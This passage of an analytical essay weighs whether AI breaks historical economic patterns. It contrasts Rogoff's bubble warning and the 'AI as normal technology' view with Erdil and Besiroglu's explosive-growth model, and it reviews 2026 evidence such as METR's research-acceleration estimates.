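On November 12, 2026, Rogoff spoke at the Bank of Korea in Seoul. *Korea's AI windfall comes with risks* (Im, 2026) quotes him in English as saying, "There is clearly going to be a bursting of the AI bubble". He said the burst would be very painful, especially in Korea, which he compared to a suburb of Silicon Valley because its chip makers have profited so much from the boom.

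Some Korean coverage made Rogoff sound even surer. 배 (2026), in *로고프 "AI 열풍 붕괴 100% 확신, 한국도 타격"⋯확장재정에 경고*, reports that he was "100%" certain of a huge collapse. 김 (2026), in *“AI 거품 꺼지면 한국 고통스러울 것…언제일진 몰라”*, uses the Korean word for "clear", which matches Im's English quotation. Rogoff may have said both, since 배 reports that he repeated the warning several times, but "clearly" is safer to quote.

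Rogoff gave no date for the crash, which matters more than his choice of adverb. According to 김, he said it might come only after prices had tripled again. If prices tripled and then fell by 60%, they would still be 20% higher than on the day he spoke, so an investor could believe the forecast and have no reason to sell.

AI profits and rising asset prices bring in extra tax revenue, and Rogoff advised Korea not to treat that revenue as permanent. Spending commitments are hard to reverse when the money stops, and he cited research showing that countries with fairly low public debt cope better with such shocks. In the 1970s, Latin American governments also had to choose whether to treat extra revenue as permanent.

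He also rejected the claim, which he attributed to Elon Musk, that AI will create such abundance that nobody needs to worry about inflation. He said that land in Seoul will stay scarce, that AI will make minerals more expensive because it uses so many of them, and that people's wants grow along with technology.

### Are these views consistent?

A crash and a technological revolution can easily happen together, as they did with the railways. Rogoff's column on Europe ends with an old chess saying that the gods have placed the middlegame before the endgame. The endgame is an age of abundance, but Europe must first get through a period in which he says a major crisis "seems inevitable".

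In April 2025 Tyler Cowen, the host of *Conversations with Tyler*, asked Rogoff for the most plausible way the United States could avoid a painful budget adjustment, even if it was not very plausible. Rogoff chose AI, but said it would have to work "magically much better than anyone imagined". This early remark seems to contradict his columns on debt, but the likeliest way out can still be unlikely.

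Rogoff's forecasts of a shift in income toward capital and a market crash are harder to reconcile. He expects AI to move a lot of income from workers to capital, and he has said that share prices are booming because companies expect labor costs to shrink. If those companies are right, today's prices may be justified, and it is less clear why a crash should follow. The two forecasts can both come true if the profits go to companies other than those investors now favor, or if profits rise by less than investors expect. Rogoff's warning not to confuse the market with growth does not resolve this, because the question here is about profits.

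Rogoff is also something of an AI exceptionalist about work. He told Cowen that people have always found a way to "reinsert" themselves when machines took over a task, but that AI might replace them outright. He has since written that the change could come faster than anything workers have dealt with before. But he expects share prices and government debt to behave much as they always have.

Reinhart has made an exception for the COVID-19 pandemic. She told Sablik that "this time really was different", because the crisis did not begin with the heavy borrowing and asset bubbles described in the book. That reason would not apply to the AI boom, in which share prices have soared and companies are borrowing more and more.

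## Whether the argument works against claims that AI breaks historical patterns

People have often predicted that a new technology would change everything at once, but adoption then took decades. Many skeptics conclude that claims of AI exceptionalism deserve the same doubt as investors' claims during a boom.

This argument uses Reinhart and Rogoff's warning that people living through something new tend to overrate how new it is. But it can't rely on their evidence, because data on financial crises don't show how long factories took to adopt electric motors or whether a machine could one day do all human work.

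The warning is also less reliable outside finance. Lenders can lose confidence today much as they did in 1340, but economic growth has changed a great deal since then. An economist in 1750 who compiled eight centuries of growth figures would have found very little lasting growth in income per person. The same warning could then have been used to dismiss a correct prediction of the Industrial Revolution.

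### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best historical case against AI exceptionalism in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. In a later guide on their newsletter of the same name, they present their view as an alternative to the "exceptionalism" of people who expect superintelligence.

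Their argument depends on keeping three things apart:

- Methods are techniques, such as large language models, that increase what AI can do.
- Applications are the products that companies build with those methods.
- Adoption is the use of those products by people and organizations, who often have to change how they work before they benefit.

Methods can improve very quickly, but the other two usually can't. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their developers needed over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Hospitals had a similar problem with a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in real use it missed two thirds of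 cases.

Electricity is their main example of slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust user counts. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the distinction between trying a product and relying on it still matters.

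One reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, might redesign the factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the position that advanced systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organization and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. Even then, laws, unions and public opposition can slow adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally wrote that their argument held even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast. Narayanan was more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defending the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Narayanan still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the framework would not need this exception if slow adoption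 were enough to keep AI normal however good the methods became.

### The bubble and the catastrophe

Some skeptics use a line from the writer Cory Doctorow's blog post *Three more AI psychoses* (Pluralistic, March 12, 2026): "The exceptional part of AI isn't the technology, it's the bubble." Doctorow took the idea of AI as a normal technology from Narayanan and Kapoor. He adds that AI companies need people to believe AI is exceptional so that investors keep investing, and that critics who call AI exceptionally evil help those companies.

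Knowing who profits from a belief is useful, but companies can profit from true beliefs too. It is also strange to single out the bubble as the exceptional part, since it resembles earlier bubbles in almost everything but size.

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe also rely on exceptionalism. When skeptics point out that humans have survived every earlier technology, the usual answer is that none of those technologies could outthink humans. Skeptics object that this answer is too convenient, because a believer can always imagine a future system powerful enough to make the historical record irrelevant, and no fact about today's AI can prove the believer wrong.

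The argument is a good objection to vague claims that AI is different. It works less well against someone who names the difference and explains what follows from it. Electricity did not automate all human work, but this is weak evidence about AI because nobody had a plausible account of how electricity would do so.

### If labor can be built

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the most precise account of how AI could differ from earlier technologies. They accept that a new technology generally has only a small chance of speeding up economic growth. Computers, cars and airplanes changed daily life while American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. They argue that AI able to do nearly all human work would be an exception, because people could increase the supply of labor by building more AI systems.

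A standard formula for a country's output is:

output = productivity × labor^0.65 × capital^0.35

Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment. If a country doubles its capital and nothing else, its output rises by about 27% (2^0.35 ≈ 1.27). Erdil and Besiroglu use an exponent of 0.3, which gives 23%. The new machines add so little because there are no extra workers to use them. The country would need more than seven times as much capital to double its output, and the cost of replacing worn-out machines would eventually use up everything it saved.

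If companies can also build AI workers, they can double both capital and workers, which doubles output. The country can then build twice as much the next time, so growth continues instead of fading.

The speed of growth depends mainly on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about $15,000, using 2023 computing prices and a guess at how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, a country that invests a fifth of its output would grow by about 30% a year, which is their threshold for explosive growth. If AI workers cost ten times as much, their formula gives only about 6%, which would still be extraordinary for a rich country but not explosive. They expected computing prices to keep halving about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold higher cost in about eight years. They left out the cost of robots, which many jobs would need.

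Research by AI workers could make growth faster still, because a good idea raises the productivity of every worker and machine. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling all inputs, including research effort, would then multiply output by about 2.5 instead of 2, and the growth rate would keep rising.

All this assumes that AI can do nearly every job, that it is cheap, and that formulas fitted to ordinary economies still work in a very unusual one. Erdil and Besiroglu say the last assumption is a reason not to be confident. If AI can do the work, they think there is about an even chance of explosive growth this century.

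### How bottlenecks slow growth

A bottleneck is a step that holds up everything else. Suppose a new drug takes two years to discover and eight years to test. If AI cuts discovery to a day, the drug still takes eight years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use clinical trials as an example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but add that reformers should ask how to make trials faster instead of treating them as fixed.

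Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how much richer the world could become if AI did most tasks but not all. In one of their harsher cases, people still have to do a quarter of all tasks, and an abundance of everything else is a poor substitute for them. Workers whose tasks are automated move to the remaining quarter, which then gets four times as much labor. This quadruples the value of output, and the abundance of automated goods doubles it again, making it eight times as large as before.

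Whether an eightfold gain counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. The table shows three of their possible gains spread over different periods.

| Total gain in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (people do 25% of tasks) | 23% a year | 11% a year | 5% a year |
| 32 times (people do 10% of tasks) | 41% a year | 19% a year | 9% a year |
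| 100 times (10% of tasks, milder bottlenecks) | 58% a year | 26% a year | 12% a year |

If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, none of these gains produces growth of 30% a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the pace of adoption even if Erdil and Besiroglu are right about how much AI can eventually produce. The gains are upper limits, because the calculation assumes an unlimited supply of whatever AI makes.

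Erdil and Besiroglu considered several other bottlenecks, including regulation, energy and land, and judged each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They are persuasive on energy and land, since people use only a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and have built on less than 2% of its habitable land. Their case is weaker on the speed of construction. Their best precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak. They suggest that doubling that peak rate with AI's help is not far-fetched, but no large economy has ever grown by about 30% a year.

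### Which past cases count

Whether history supports a forecast that AI will greatly speed up economic growth depends on which past changes AI is compared with. Growth accelerated by a large and lasting amount with the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, but not with electricity, cars or computers.

The second group has the same flaw as a list of financial crises, because people choose its members by how they turned out. A fairer count might start with the invention of farming, about a hundred centuries ago. Two such breaks in that time imply a chance of about 2% per century, before taking into account anything known about AI.

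Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about AI's future disagree mostly about how technological change works and much less about the technology itself. This explains why experts who have seen the same evidence can still disagree so much. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues nearly the opposite, that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can. That is too simple, since two people could agree that it will and still disagree by decades about when businesses would use it.

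The different parts of the claim that AI breaks historical patterns have different histories. Predictions that AI will soon match people have a poor record. The organizers of a famous 1956 conference at Dartmouth College hoped to make significant progress with ten men in two months. The slow adoption of electricity counts against predictions that AI will spread quickly. But machines have never been able to do all the work, so no past case can show what would happen to growth if they could. The only guides to that question are economic models and arguments about bottlenecks.

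### The evidence of 2026

AI's abilities grew very fast in 2026. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results, including solutions to some problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades or longer. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Fields Medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research." In one result, mentioned in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026), an OpenAI model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

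Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view. That is fair about adoption, since a brilliant proof may not change how any office works. But they had also predicted that AI would far surpass people, as it has in chess, at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. Mathematical research now looks like one of those tasks, and it is much closer to ordinary scientific work than chess is.

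AI also shows signs of improving faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

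That does not mean AI became useful seven times faster. The figures come from one company's models, tested on that company's own code. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catching up and may not last.

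The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on a different METR estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report its conclusion that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI may account for about 80% of the acceleration. Partly because of this estimate, all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

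Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, also questions how much of the acceleration comes from AI. On an index that combines many test results, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step, and nobody then attributed the speedup to AI's help with research. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Both companies may have benefited from the same new training method, Anthropic later than OpenAI.

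Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking. The study is the best direct evidence against the 2027 forecast, although a test of this year's agents may be a poor guide to next year's.

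The evidence from everyday use is much less dramatic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had sped them up by 20%. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the experiment is little evidence of how much they help now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of what they gain from AI. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a November talk to historians, describes people as adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

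Narayanan and Kapoor would expect ordinary adoption alongside extraordinary progress in methods. But this pattern is weak evidence against explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu expect only once AI can do nearly all work. In their model, the last tasks to be automated matter most because they hold back all the others, so growth could look ordinary until quite late.

The two views would be easier to tell apart if the AI Futures Project's forecast came true. If AI could replace the best researchers in 2027 but productivity were still growing by 2 or 3% a year well into the 2030s, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organizations to limit the pace of change however capable AI becomes. If productivity growth instead rose to 10% within a few years, electricity would have been the wrong comparison.
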